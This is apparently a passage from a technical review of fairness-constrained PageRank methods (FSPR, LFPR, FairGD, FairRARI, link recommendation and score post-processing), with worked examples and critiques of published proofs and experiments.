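| Kariotakis and Konar | 1,222 | 16,717 | 0.25 |

All three use a restart probability of 0.15 and uniform restarts, so these settings do not explain the difference, and none of the papers comments on it. The last row is missing about 2,300 links, possibly because someone merged each pair of mutual links into one and then kept only one direction. That would change the flows between the groups and might explain the difference, but this is a guess.

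The figure of 0.48 is harder to explain. Two extra blogs and 64 fewer links are unlikely to move the share by 0.15. Wang and colleagues do not state the order of the groups in their table, and their retweet shares of 0.42 and 0.58 look reversed compared with the 2021 paper. But their blog shares are 0.48 and 0.52, so the left-leaning blogs would be close to parity in either order. The crossing ratios suggest a large gap, but they come from the same paper as the 0.33 and so do not independently support it.

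The disagreement affects how large a correction appears to be needed. Reaching parity requires moving at least 0.23 of the total score if the left-leaning blogs start at 0.25, at least 0.15 if they start at 0.33, and almost none if they start at 0.48.

### Tests with other targets

On most of these networks, moving about 2% of the score would be enough to reach parity. The experiments mostly test other targets. Wang and colleagues set the first group's target to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, regardless of the group's size, and divide the remainder equally among the other groups. Kariotakis and Konar also vary the first group's target and divide the remainder equally. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues try a range of targets on the real networks, and use 0.5 when they compare utility loss across different levels of homophily.

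Some of the resulting allocations would be strange policies. The German-language Twitch network has four groups with 57%, 4%, 2% and 37% of the members. A target of 0.4 for the largest group leaves 0.2 for each of the others, so members of the smallest group would average about eight times the mean score, whereas parity would give them the mean. Much of the utility loss in these experiments therefore comes from moving a network away from parity.

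## Meeting the target by changing the random walk

The restart probability γ, the restart vector and the transition matrix together determine the walk, and changing any of them can move score from one group to another. The crudest change is to raise γ to 1. The walker then never follows a link, so the scores equal the restart vector, and a uniform restart vector gives every node a score of 1/n. This satisfies parity exactly, but the scores are useless as a ranking because they are the same for every network of n nodes. The methods below leave γ unchanged and alter the walk in ways that let links still influence the scores.

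### Moving the restarts

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues leave the transition matrix alone and choose a new restart vector. They call this Fairness-Sensitive PageRank, or FSPR. It relies on the fact that PageRank is the average of the personalised versions, weighted by the restart vector. If q(i) is the red group's total when every restart lands on node i, then

PR(R) = Σ v(i)q(i), summed over all nodes i

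The red total is therefore linear in the restart vector. In the five-person network, q is 0.13 for Ana, 0.16 for Ben, 0.24 for Cem, 0.42 for Dora and 0.51 for Eli, so moving restarts from Ana to Eli raises the red total.

A weighted average can't be higher than its highest term or lower than its lowest. This gives the feasibility lemma, which states that a restart vector with PR(R) = φ exists if and only if some node has q(i) ≤ φ and some node has q(j) ≥ φ. If two such nodes have different values, dividing the restarts between them meets the target when the fraction (φ − q(i))/(q(j) − q(i)) goes to j. For the five people, any target between 0.13 and 0.51 is possible, which includes parity at 0.4 but excludes 0.6.

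Parity can also fall outside the range. Suppose 90 fans (red) follow some of 10 celebrities (blue), the celebrities follow only each other, and nobody follows a fan. A walker who restarts at a fan moves to a celebrity at the next link, and no link leads back to a fan, so q is 0.15 for every fan and 0 for every celebrity. No restart vector can give the fans more than 0.15, but parity requires 0.9.

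Checking feasibility is cheap, because the q values satisfy an equation much like PageRank's own:

q(i) = γ × (1 if i is red, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × Σ P[i,j]q(j), summed over all nodes j

Repeated substitution solves it in about the time of one PageRank run.

Many restart vectors usually meet the target. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues choose the one whose scores are closest to the original ones in squared distance. Let Q be the table whose row i holds the personalised scores for node i, and let p₀ be the original scores. The problem is to

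minimise ‖Qᵀv − p₀‖² subject to Σ v(i)q(i) = φ, Σ v(i) = 1 and v(i) ≥ 0

This is a convex programme, so a standard solver finds the best answer. For the five people and a target of 0.4, the best restart vector sends 1% of restarts to Ana, 16% to Ben, 6% to Cem, 36% to Dora and 41% to Eli. The red members receive about three quarters of the restarts, up from two fifths. Shifting the scores by 0.107 takes such a large change because restarts make up only 15% of the walker's steps.

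When the target is near the edge of the feasible range, nearly all restarts must go to very few nodes. A target of 0.5 would require at least 88% of restarts to land on Eli, since nobody else has a q above 0.5. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found the same problem in DBLP, the co-authorship network. For targets up to 0.3, the utility loss of FSPR was close to the lowest possible for any scoring. From 0.4 upwards it rose steeply, because very few authors have a q above 0.4 and nearly all the restarts had to go to them. Women make up 17% of the authors, so the steep loss occurs only at targets well above parity.

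FSPR has a lower loss in networks with homophily. In the network of political books, where q is high for one side and low for the other, its loss was almost the lowest possible. In the simulated networks with a target of 0.5, the loss peaked when neither group had a linking preference, because every node then has a similar q and moving restarts gains little.

### A faster approximation of FSPR

The table Q has n² entries, almost all of them nonzero, which is about ten trillion numbers for a network of three million people. Kumar, Dixit and Saxena (2026), in *Fairness-Sensitive PageRank Approximation*, replace the whole calculation with a formula that needs only each node's group and number of incoming links. They use a mean-field approximation, a technique from physics that replaces the individual neighbours with an average.

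They first guess the restart vector instead of optimising it. Each group receives its target share of the restarts, and each member's part is proportional to the member's incoming links. They then assume that the nodes linking to a given node are typical of the network. If node u in group C has d(u) incoming links, the group has D_C and the network has D, the approximate score is

p(u) ≈ γφ_C × d(u)/D_C + (1 − γ) × d(u)/D

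The approximation is much faster than the exact method. On a co-authorship network of 16,501 people, the exact method took 1,329 seconds and the approximation took 0.02 seconds. On a LinkedIn network of 3.2 million people, the exact method ran out of memory, an iterative solver took 39 minutes, and the approximation took under 7 seconds. On all six networks tested, the approximation's scores had a correlation of between 0.94 and 0.99 with those from the slower methods.

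The formula's weakness is that the target has a weight of only 15% in a group's total score, γφ_C + (1 − γ)D_C/D, while the group's existing share of incoming links has the other 85%. The two red members of the five-person network have three of the eight incoming links, so with a target of 0.4 they would get 0.379. If women in DBLP have about 16% of the links, a target of 0.3 would give them only about 0.18.

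Kumar and colleagues report gaps between 0.0001 and 0.019, but they set each group's target to its share of the nodes, and most of these networks were probably near that target already. In the experiments, they iterate a more detailed version of the formula, but it uses the same guess as its restart vector and does not correct a group's total when it misses the target.

The reported errors in individual scores are also large relative to the scores themselves. The mean absolute error for the retweet network is 0.000061, but with about 18,500 users, the average score is only about 0.000054. A high correlation is possible despite errors of this size if the approximation gets the few highest scores roughly right. The method may be good for estimating which nodes rank high under FSPR, but it does not enforce a target.

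### Making every node divide its score by the target

The other family of methods in the 2021 paper, Locally Fair PageRank (LFPR), imposes the target on every node. Each node must pass a fraction φ of its score to red nodes and 1 − φ to blue nodes, regardless of who its neighbours are. The restart vector must be split the same way, which a uniform vector already is when the target is demographic parity.

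In the neighbourhood version, a node divides a share φ of its score equally among the red nodes it links to, and the remaining 1 − φ equally among the blue ones. If it links to no nodes of one colour, it divides that colour's share equally among all nodes of that colour in the network. For example, Ana follows only Ben, who is blue. With φ = 0.4, she gives him 0.6 of her score and gives 0.2 each to Dora and Eli, the only red nodes.

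This version can treat neighbours very unequally. Take a node with one red and four blue neighbours and φ = 0.5. The red neighbour gets 1/2 and each blue one 1/8. The other versions pay all neighbours the same and send the remainder, called the residual, elsewhere:

- The four blue neighbours must receive 1/2 between them, so each gets 1/8.
- The red neighbour also gets 1/8.
- The remaining 3/8 goes to red nodes that need not be neighbours, which brings the red part to 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2.

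Suppose a node has *b* blue neighbours and *a* red ones, and the red ones are too few. Each neighbour gets (1 − *φ*)/*b* and the residual is *φ* − (1 − *φ*)*a*/*b*. If the blue neighbours are too few, the colours swap roles.

The versions differ in who receives the residual. The uniform version divides it equally among members of the underrepresented colour. The proportional version divides it in proportion to their original PageRank, so most of it goes to members who were already prominent. The optimised version searches for the division that brings the final scores closest to the originals. That search is not convex, so Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues try random directions and keep the best. This takes a few hundred rounds, each with a few hundred PageRank runs.

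### Why local fairness is enough, and what else it gives

LFPR meets its target exactly, on any network. To prove this, add up the PageRank equation over the red nodes. Each node i passes φp(i) to red nodes when the walker follows a link, and the scores p(i) sum to 1, so links deliver φ in total. Restarts also deliver a fraction φ. Therefore

PR(R) = (1 − γ)φ + γφ = φ

Even the fans reach 0.9 this way, because every fan and every celebrity must now send 90% of their score to fans nobody follows.

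In a second theorem, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues prove that personalised PageRank is fair for every node if and only if the transition matrix is locally fair. When all restarts land on node i, i's own group receives a score of γ regardless of the links. Their definition of fairness excludes this amount and requires the red group to get a fraction φ of the remaining 1 − γ. The red group's score, q(i), must therefore be φ(1 − γ) if i is blue and φ(1 − γ) + γ if i is red.

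One direction repeats the proof above with all restarts at i. For the other, suppose every q has the required value, and let t be the fraction of node i's score that goes to red nodes. The average q among the nodes that i passes score to is then φ(1 − γ) + γt. Putting this into the equation for q(i) and cancelling the restart term on both sides leaves

φ(1 − γ) = (1 − γ)(φ(1 − γ) + γt)

Dividing by 1 − γ gives φ = φ − γφ + γt, so t = φ. Since i could be any node, every node splits its score among the groups in the target proportions.

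FSPR therefore can't make every personalised version fair, because it doesn't change the transition matrix, and anyone who wants this stronger property has to accept a rule for every node.

That rule can cause a large loss. In the experiments, the loss of the LFPR methods varied smoothly with the target, without the sharp rise seen with FSPR, but it grew as the groups became more homophilic or more heterophilic. The neighbourhood version did badly on the political books, where most nodes have neighbours of only one colour. With φ = 0.5, it strongly promoted the few books that link the two sides. The optimised version often came close to the lowest possible loss.

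LFPR also changes networks in which a group already has exactly its target share, because most nodes still have the wrong mix of neighbours and the method rewrites their links. Kariotakis and Konar tested FSPR and the LFPR methods with targets equal to the original shares and found that about half of the total score typically moved between nodes. For FSPR, an exact solver should have found a loss of zero, because the original restart vector already meets the target, whereas the loss for LFPR comes from its rule for rewriting links.

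### FairWalk and CrossWalk

Two related methods change how likely the walker is to follow each existing link, without adding new links. Both were designed for node2vec, which samples random walks to give each node a numerical description for use in machine learning.

In FairWalk, the walker first chooses a group, with equal chances among the groups present in the neighbourhood, and then chooses a neighbour from that group. Wang and colleagues replace the equal chances with the targets. This gives the neighbourhood version of LFPR without the jumps, so a node with only blue neighbours still passes its whole score to blue nodes. CrossWalk gives extra weight to links that lead towards or across the boundary between groups.

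Neither method guarantees the target, and FairWalk can move the red total further from it. With φ = 0.4 in the five-person network, FairWalk changes only how Cem and Dora divide their scores, because only they follow both colours. It reduces the share each gives to a red member from 0.5 to 0.4. Ana and Ben follow no red members and still give them nothing, so the red total falls from 0.293 to 0.235.

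### Reweighting links with the total in view

Wang and colleagues aim at the group totals and let individual nodes be as one-sided as they like. Their method, FairGD, adjusts the weights of existing links step by step to reduce the fairness loss, which is the mean squared gap between group totals and targets. At each step it needs to know how the loss responds to each weight. If q_k(j) is the total of group k when all restarts land on j, the answer is

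∂L/∂P[i,j] = 2(1 − γ)/(γK) × p(i) × Σ (total of group k − φ_k) × q_k(j), summed over the K groups

A higher weight on the link from i to j sends more of i's score to j, so the effect is proportional to p(i). The term q_k(j) determines where that score goes next, because it measures how much of the walk from j ends up in group k. The gap in the brackets determines whether that is desirable.

For two groups, this comes down to moving weight towards neighbours with a higher q, especially at nodes with high scores. Ana and Eli follow one person each and have nothing to adjust. The other three people offer these choices:

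| Node | Move weight from | Move weight to | Node's score × difference in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | Cem | 0.028 |
| Cem | Ana | Dora | 0.042 |
| Dora | Ana | Eli | 0.069 |

Dora's links matter most. Ben follows only blue members, but his links can help too because Cem's score is more likely than Ana's to reach the red group.

After each step, the weights of a node's links may no longer add up to 1, or some may be negative. FairGD replaces them with the nearest permitted set and continues until the loss stops falling, possibly at only a local optimum. Several sets of weights can meet the same target. One set that achieves parity in this example has Cem and Dora each give 65% of their score to their red neighbour and 35% to Ana.

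A restricted version also limits how much each link's weight can change. A weight w must stay between (1 − δ)w − ε and (1 + δ)w + ε. With δ = ε = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 can move between 0.35 and 0.65, so the solution above is just within the limits.

The limits are loose for nodes with many links. If a node has 20 equal links, each has a weight of 0.05, and the limits let that weight fall to zero or triple. This probably explains why the restricted and unrestricted versions gave similar results on the political blogs, which average about 16 links each. The limits made more difference on MIND, a network of 2,269 news articles that average five links each, where the restricted versions missed targets above 0.5.

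### How far reweighting can go

With uniform restarts, reweighting has limits that no algorithm can overcome. Let r be a group's share of the nodes. Its total consists of γr from restarts and (1 − γ) times whatever arrives through links. Links can deliver anything between none of the score and all of it, so

γr ≤ total of the group ≤ 1 − γ + γr

Parity is always within these bounds, because the target r is at least γr and the upper bound exceeds r by (1 − γ)(1 − r), which is never negative. But the bounds assume that suitable links exist. The fans have no incoming links, so they stay at γr = 0.135 however the existing links are weighted. A group whose only incoming links come from its own members can reach parity only if it stops passing score to outsiders.

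Some targets in the published experiments are outside the bounds. For the network of 105 political books, the most extreme test gives 0.9 to the left-leaning books and 0.05 each to the neutral and right-leaning ones. The right-leaning books make up 47% of the network, so restarts alone give them 0.07, and no reweighting can lower that to 0.05.

### Conflicting reports on FairGD

Wang and colleagues report that FairGD generally matched or beat the other methods on fairness loss across five networks, while changing the transition matrix much less. On MIND, where all the methods they compared almost met the targets, FairGD changed the matrix least. But Kariotakis and Konar leave FairGD, FairWalk and CrossWalk out of their comparison because these methods "substantially violate the target fairness level".

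Both reports can be true, because a method can come closer to the target than its rivals and still miss it. Kariotakis and Konar want methods that guarantee the target, and theirs does so by correcting the scores directly. The disagreement also depends on which targets are tested. Wang and colleagues find that both the fairness loss and the change in weights grow as the target moves away from the original share, and most of the tested targets are far from that share.

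The comparison with LFPR also needs a correction. Wang and colleagues ran the LFPR methods with uniform restarts, although the guarantee requires restarts that follow the target. With a locally fair matrix and uniform restarts, the red total is (1 − γ)φ + γr, which misses the target by γ(r − φ). The miss is zero at parity, where φ = r, but 0.06 for a group with half of the nodes and a target of 0.9. FairGD can beat LFPR on such a test only because LFPR ran without one of its two parts.

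Wang and colleagues also measured how well each method preserved the order of nodes within their groups, using Spearman's coefficient. The results vary widely:

| Network | FairGD | FairWalk and CrossWalk |
|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Blogs | 0.44 to 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.61 |
| Slashdot | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.15 |

For the political books and the retweets, they report only that the values were close to zero for every method. The correction can't easily explain this, because one group of Twitter users starts with 0.42 of the score, so a target of 0.4 should need very little change. Ties may be partly responsible, since users whom nobody retweets share the same lowest score and their order in the original ranking is arbitrary. Until someone explains the near-zero values, the good result on MIND is weak evidence that FairGD preserves rankings in general.

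A small change to the matrix as a whole can still alter some links drastically. Wang and colleagues show this in a network of 34 members of a karate club, which split into two factions of 17. When the target for one faction was 0.1, the unrestricted version of FairGD came closest to it but removed a large proportion of the links inside that faction. FairGD never adds a link, but it may delete one by reducing its weight to zero.

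### Adding new links

If the existing links are the problem, the remaining option is to add some. Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Link Recommendations for PageRank Fairness*, work out what one new link does to the red total. Suppose node x has m neighbours and gains a link to y. Let q̄ be the average q of its current neighbours, let c(y) be x's score when all restarts land on y, and let c̄ be the average of the same quantity over the current neighbours. The red total changes by

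p(x) × ((1 − γ)/γ)(q(y) − q̄) / (m + 1 − ((1 − γ)/γ)(c(y) − c̄))

The denominator is always positive, so the link raises the red total if and only if q(y) is greater than q̄. The node y need not be red. For example, a link from Ana to Cem would raise the red total although both are blue, because Cem's q of 0.24 is higher than that of Ben, Ana's only current neighbour. The best sources have high scores and few links, because a new link then receives a large share of a high score.

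Ana meets both conditions. If she also followed Eli, the red total would rise from 0.293 to 0.536, well past parity. A single link has less effect in a large network, but the method still cannot stop exactly at a target. The table compares this link with the three corrections that reach parity.

| | Original | FSPR | LFPR (neighbourhood) | Reweighted links | New link, Ana to Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
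| Ana (blue) | 0.287 | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.238 | 0.244 |
| Ben (blue) | 0.274 | 0.238 | 0.205 | 0.233 | 0.134 |
| Cem (blue) | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.129 | 0.087 |
| Dora (red) | 0.184 | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.238 | 0.282 |
| Eli (red) | 0.108 | 0.162 | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.254 |
| Red total | 0.293 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.536 |
| Squared distance | | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.056 |

The same parity target affects people's scores unequally. Under LFPR, Ana loses almost nothing, while Ben loses a quarter of his score because Ana now sends 40% of her score to people she doesn't follow.

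Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues tested link recommendation on five networks. They picked a tenth of the nodes at random and gave each ten new links, one at a time. Standard recommendation methods hardly changed the group totals. Choosing the links by the formula raised the disadvantaged group's total in all five.

However, people can ignore a recommendation, so a classifier trained on the existing network was used to estimate each link's chance of acceptance. For the blogs, links chosen only for fairness had an average estimated chance of 0.30, lower than the 0.35 for random links. Weighting each link's benefit by its chance of acceptance raised the average to 0.68 and gave up only a little of the gain in fairness. But the same classifier was used both to select and to evaluate these links, and acceptance was not tested with real users.

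### What these changes would mean on a platform

Wang and colleagues prefer reweighting because a social network can do it by showing people more or less of what their connections post. They regard the restart settings as parameters of PageRank that nobody can control in practice. This seems right if the walk models how attention moves among users, because changing the restart vector in a calculation does not change where their attention goes. It seems wrong if the platform computes PageRank itself and publishes the ranking. A bibliographic service that ranks authors, for example, could adopt FSPR by editing one input, and its users would see no change except in the ranking.

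In personalised recommendations, the restart vector represents the user who will receive them, so moving the restarts to someone else would defeat the purpose. LFPR still works because it changes the transition matrix and leaves the restarts at the user. In a feed, if a user follows only one woman, the neighbourhood version of LFPR would give her the women's entire share. The residual versions would fill part of the feed with strangers, whom some users might welcome but did not ask for.

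Reweighting uses only the connections that users chose. Cem would see more of Dora and less of Ana, and would probably not notice. That makes the method easy to introduce and easy to abuse. Wang and colleagues warn that it could also be used to quietly suppress or amplify content. They recommend independent audits and clear documentation of the goals.

Recommending links is more open because users see each suggestion and can refuse it. It is also slower, and the platform can't guarantee a particular group total. But an accepted link stays in the network and affects every later calculation, including those unrelated to PageRank.

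## Meeting the target by correcting the scores directly

The most direct way to reach a target is to run ordinary PageRank and then edit the scores until the group totals match the target. Computer scientists call this post-processing. It works for any target on any network because the edited scores don't have to come from a random walk.

### The smallest change to finished scores

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues worked out which φ-fair scoring has the lowest squared distance from the original scores. They used it as a benchmark because no other φ-fair scoring can have a lower utility loss.

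Suppose the red group is short by Δ, so its members must gain Δ in total and the blue members must lose Δ in total. The sum of squared changes is lowest when everyone in a group changes by the same amount. If one red member gained more than another, moving a little of the gain from the first to the second would lower the sum. So each red member gains Δ/n_R and each blue member loses Δ/n_B.

Scores can't be negative, however. A blue member with less than the deduction drops to zero, and the other blue members must lose more to make up the difference. The new score of member i in group k is

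x(i) = max(0, p(i) − λ_k)

where λ_k is whatever number makes the group's total equal φ_k. It is negative for a group that gains.

Suppose two red members have scores of 0.10 each and three blue members have scores of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05. Parity requires a red total of 0.40, so each red member gains 0.10. The blue members must lose 0.20 in total. An equal split would take 0.067 from each, but the last one has only 0.05, so that member's score drops to zero and the other two lose 0.075 each.

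| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| Red 2 | 0.10 | 0.200 |
| Blue 1 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Blue 2 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Blue 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

The correction reduces the weakest blue member's score to zero, while the strongest loses 15%, so the rule is hardest on the blue members with the lowest scores. It also puts both red members ahead of the second blue member, whose original score was two and a half times that of either.

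Kariotakis and Konar write that the 2021 procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. As described, though, it gives the same answer here. It first takes 0.05 from each of the three blue members, which reduces the last one's score to zero, and then takes 0.025 from each of the other two.

Correcting the scores does not always reduce some of them to zero. With uniform restarts, ordinary PageRank gives every node at least γ/n, so no score reaches zero if the deduction Δ/n_B is at most γ/n, or equivalently if Δ ≤ γn_B/n. For the 92 political books, this limit on Δ is about 0.08 and the gap from parity is at most 0.01, so enforcing parity reduces no book's score to zero.

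The correction is riskier for the political blogs. If their gap is 0.15, each right-leaning blog's score falls by about 0.29/n, almost twice the guaranteed minimum. A right-leaning blog that nobody links to would probably end up with a score of zero.

In the five-person network, post-processing gives Ana 0.251, Ben 0.238, Cem 0.111, Dora 0.238 and Eli 0.162. FSPR, which moves the restarts, produced the same scores. It can match the smallest possible change whenever some valid restart vector leads to those scores.

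Post-processing is easy to add to existing software because it needs only the scores and the groups. For example, the Python library pygrank can add a fairness step to personalised PageRank in one line of code. According to pygrank's *Fairness* page, the library also includes LFPR, in which every node splits its score among the groups in the target proportions.

### PageRank as the lowest point of a function

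Kariotakis and Konar object that post-processing ignores the network. It lowers a blue member's score by the same amount whether that member is at the centre of the blue group or at its edge. Their method, FairRARI, corrects the scores repeatedly while PageRank is running, so that each correction spreads along the links.

They start from a function that has PageRank as its lowest point. In an undirected network where node i has d(i) links, it is, apart from a constant factor,

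f(x) = (1 − γ) × Σ (x(i)/d(i) − x(j)/d(j))² + γ × Σ (x(i) − v(i))²/d(i)

The first sum runs over all links i–j and is zero when every node has the same score per link, as in the solution for a walker without restarts. The second runs over all nodes and is zero when the scores equal the restart vector. The PageRank scores balance the two sums by minimizing f, and setting the slope of f to zero gives the PageRank equation.

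The function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl. It therefore has a single lowest point among all lists of scores, and also a single lowest point among the lists that meet the group targets. Kariotakis and Konar define the fair PageRank as the lowest point among the lists that meet the targets.

The problem is still to find the permitted list nearest to the original scores. The difference between f(x) and its minimum is a kind of squared distance from those scores, but the links affect how it is measured. A change adds less to this distance if it falls on well-connected nodes and if their neighbours change with them.

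### One PageRank step, then one correction

FairRARI looks for this point with a short loop:

1. Do one ordinary PageRank step: y = (1 − γ)Pᵀx + γv.
2. Replace y with the nearest list that meets the targets, and call the result x.
3. Repeat until x stops changing.

The second step is a projection that applies the same post-processing rule as above to unfinished scores. Wang and colleagues' FairGD also uses projections, but on link weights. Here are some rounds of the loop for the five-person network, with everyone starting at 0.2 and a red target of 0.4.

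| | After round 1 | Round 2, PageRank step | Round 2, projection | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (blue) | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.261 | 0.259 |
| Ben (blue) | 0.200 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.231 |
| Cem (blue) | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.110 |
| Dora (red) | 0.285 | 0.177 | 0.213 | 0.240 |
| Eli (red) | 0.115 | 0.151 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| Red total | 0.400 | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The first round needs no correction. In the second, the links move 0.072 out of the red group's total score, and the projection restores it by adding 0.036 to each red score and subtracting 0.024 from each blue one. Every round ends with a projection, so the group totals meet the target whenever the loop stops.

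To carry out the projection, a program has to find λ_k for each group. A larger λ_k gives a smaller total, so it can search by bisection, halving an interval that contains the answer. For the three blue scores of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05 and a target of 0.6, the search starts between −0.15 and 0.50:

- The midpoint is 0.175, which leaves a total of 0.40. That is too low, so λ must be smaller.
- The next midpoint is 0.0125, which leaves 0.7625. That is too high, so λ must be larger.
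- The next is 0.094, which leaves about 0.56, so λ must be smaller again.

The search converges to 0.075, and after twenty halvings the interval is narrower than one millionth. Each halving needs one pass over the group's scores, so for a fixed precision the computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The groups don't affect each other, so a computer can process them in parallel.

### What the loop amounts to

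If nobody ends at zero, the final scores satisfy the equation

x = (1 − γ)Pᵀx + γv − λ

where λ lists the deduction for each node's group. Each node receives γ/n − λ_k where it used to receive γ/n from restarts. That is ordinary PageRank with a different restart vector, one that treats all members of a group alike. For the five people, FairRARI is equivalent to sending 38% of the restarts to each red member and 8% to each blue one.

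PageRank scores are linear in the restart probabilities, so with two groups we could get the same scores without a loop. We would run PageRank once with all restarts spread over the red members and once with all restarts spread over the blue members, then mix the two results in the proportion that meets the target. FairRARI goes beyond FSPR only when the target is so extreme that one group's restart probabilities would have to be negative. This is impossible in a random walk, but a projection can keep subtracting from that group's scores.

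The same equation explains why FairRARI often reduces low scores less than post-processing does. If no links cross between the groups, each group's scores are proportional to the restarts it receives, so FairRARI multiplies every score in the group by the same factor. Post-processing subtracts the same amount from every score, which reduces the lowest scores by the largest proportion.

### Does the loop find the best answer?

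Kariotakis and Konar prove that the loop converges and that it ends at the lowest permitted point of f. Both proofs have a gap.

The convergence proof has two parts. A PageRank step brings any two lists of scores closer together by a factor of at least 1 − γ, and a projection onto a convex set never moves two lists further apart. Together they would shrink all differences by at least 15% per round, so the loop could settle on only one list.

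But the first part holds for the sum of absolute differences, and the second for squared distance. A step can increase squared distance. If ten people who follow only one celebrity each gain a little score, the next step passes it all to the celebrity, and one large difference adds more to squared distance than ten small ones. In an undirected network, the 15% reduction is guaranteed if every node has the same number of links. If the numbers of links differ only slightly, a step still shrinks all squared distances, though perhaps by less. If they differ a lot, it can increase some of them. The loop may well converge anyway, as it does for the five people, but the proof doesn't establish this for networks in general.

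The optimality proof has a similar problem, which can be shown with a network of three people linked in a line. The first two people form one group and the third forms the other, so parity gives the groups 2/3 and 1/3 of the total score.

| | Original | Where the loop settles | Lowest permitted point of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.257 | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| Middle | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.454 |
| Last | 0.257 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

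The difference is small here. It arises because the projection gives a change of 0.01 the same weight at every node, while f gives it less weight at a node with many links. In an undirected network, this can be fixed by subtracting λ_k × d(i) from each score in the projection, which makes well-connected members lose more. Both halves of the convergence proof then hold in the same measure of distance, and the loop ends at the permitted point where f is lowest.

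Directed networks raise another difficulty, because the function f makes sense for them only if the walk is time-reversible, meaning that in the long run the walker goes from i to j as often as from j to i. This is always true when links have no direction. In a directed network, it requires at least that every link has a return link, so the condition fails here because Ana does not follow Cem back.

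Kariotakis and Konar therefore propose a condition they regard as weaker, that the walk is reversible once the restarts are included, but this condition is very demanding. If two nodes have no link between them, the walker can move directly from one to the other only by a restart, and the flows in the two directions are equal only if both nodes have the same score. Most pairs of nodes in a real network have no link, so nearly all nodes would need the same PageRank.

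They tested the condition on the political blogs and Slashdot and concluded that both networks come very close to meeting it. For the blogs, the mean error is 0.0000009, but that is an average over the roughly 1.5 million ordered pairs that 1,222 blogs make. The errors add up to roughly 1.3, and the highest possible sum is 2, so the blog network is far from reversible. FairRARI still meets its targets on directed networks, but the claim that it is optimal there has little support.

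### The political books at a target of 0.9

Post-processing can reduce the scores of some group members to zero, most clearly in the network of 92 political books. Kariotakis and Konar set a target share of 0.9 for the left-leaning books. Post-processing gave 37 of the 49 right-leaning books, about 75%, a score of zero. FairRARI met the same target and left every book with a positive score.

This fits the argument about segregated networks, since very few links connect books with different political leanings. The right-leaning books' total score had to fall from 0.53 to 0.10, and FairRARI could achieve most of that reduction by scaling the scores down.

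But 0.9 is far from demographic parity, which is about 0.47 here, and neither method needs to erase anyone to reach that.

FairRARI can also reduce people's scores to zero, and in some networks this happens even when the target is parity. In the earlier example of 90 fans who follow some of 10 celebrities, parity leaves the celebrities with a total score of 0.1. Every link leads to a celebrity, so each PageRank step gives them a total of 0.865 and the projection has to remove 0.765. This takes at least 0.0765 from each celebrity who keeps any score, so any celebrity whose score before the projection is 12% or more below the celebrities' average ends at zero.

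### Distance, order and running time

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairRARI with FSPR and LFPR on the 22 data sets described earlier, using post-processing as the bound. FairRARI's total variation distance, the fraction of the score that moves between members, was consistently much lower than that of the older methods and close to the bound.

The bound is the size of the gap, so a result close to it means that FairRARI moves little score unnecessarily. It doesn't show that FairRARI divides the loss sensibly among the members whose scores it lowers.

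If a network already meets its target, FairRARI returns the original PageRank, since the projection has nothing to correct. This is an advantage over LFPR when the target is parity, because most of the data sets start close to parity.

FairRARI also had the highest Kendall's tau on most data sets and at most targets, so it usually preserved the original order better than FSPR and LFPR did.

No method has a lower squared distance or total variation than post-processing, and it is simpler than FairRARI, so someone who cares only about staying close to the original scores has no reason to prefer FairRARI. Kariotakis and Konar treat post-processing only as a benchmark because it erases members and ignores the links.

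Kariotakis and Konar tested four groups on the six Twitch networks, which are in different languages. FairRARI met all four targets, and its total variation was again close to the bound. On the German-language network, its total variation was lower than that of the older methods with only two groups. They present this as success on a harder problem, but the comparison is rough because the two tests have different groups and different gaps to close.

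They also say they know of no earlier algorithm that guarantees the targets for more than two groups. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their algorithms could be extended to more than two. This is straightforward for LFPR, because if every node and the restart vector give each group its target fraction, the group totals match the targets for any number of groups.

FairRARI took at most about 10% longer than ordinary PageRank, while some of the older methods took more than 50 times as long. The older methods were written in C++ and FairRARI in Python, so Kariotakis and Konar compared each one with ordinary PageRank written in the same language. They concede that the large differences may come from the implementations.

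The stopping rule is also loose for big networks. The loop ends when the scores from two successive rounds differ by less than n × 10⁻⁶, where n is the number of nodes. For the 18,470 Twitter users in the retweet network, that threshold is about 0.018, or almost 2% of the total score. Ordinary PageRank used the same rule, so the comparison of running times is fair, but the individual scores may not be very precise.

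### Adding a minimum score

Group totals alone can't prevent erasure, so Kariotakis and Konar add a second kind of constraint, called α-min-fairness. They choose a subset A_k of each group and require every member of it to have a score of at least α_k. This constraint can be used with or without group targets.

A minimum is possible only if there is enough score to pay for it. If |A_k| is the number of protected members in group k, the conditions are:

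- Without group targets, the sum of α_k|A_k| over all groups must be at most 1.
- With group targets, α_k|A_k| must be at most φ_k for every group.

The projection is nearly the same as before, except that protected members' scores have a lower bound of α_k instead of zero. Their new score is max(α_k, y(i) − λ_k), and bisection still finds λ_k.

Suppose we guarantee each of the three blue members in the first example a score of at least 0.03, the amount restarts alone would give them in ordinary PageRank. Post-processing then produces 0.41, 0.16 and 0.03 instead of 0.425, 0.175 and 0. The two stronger members each lose 0.015 to the third. The squared distance from the original scores rises from 0.034 to 0.037, and the total variation stays at 0.20.

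A higher minimum compresses the scores further. If parity holds and everyone has protection, the highest possible minimum is 1/n, the average score. At that point all scores are equal, so they no longer produce a ranking.

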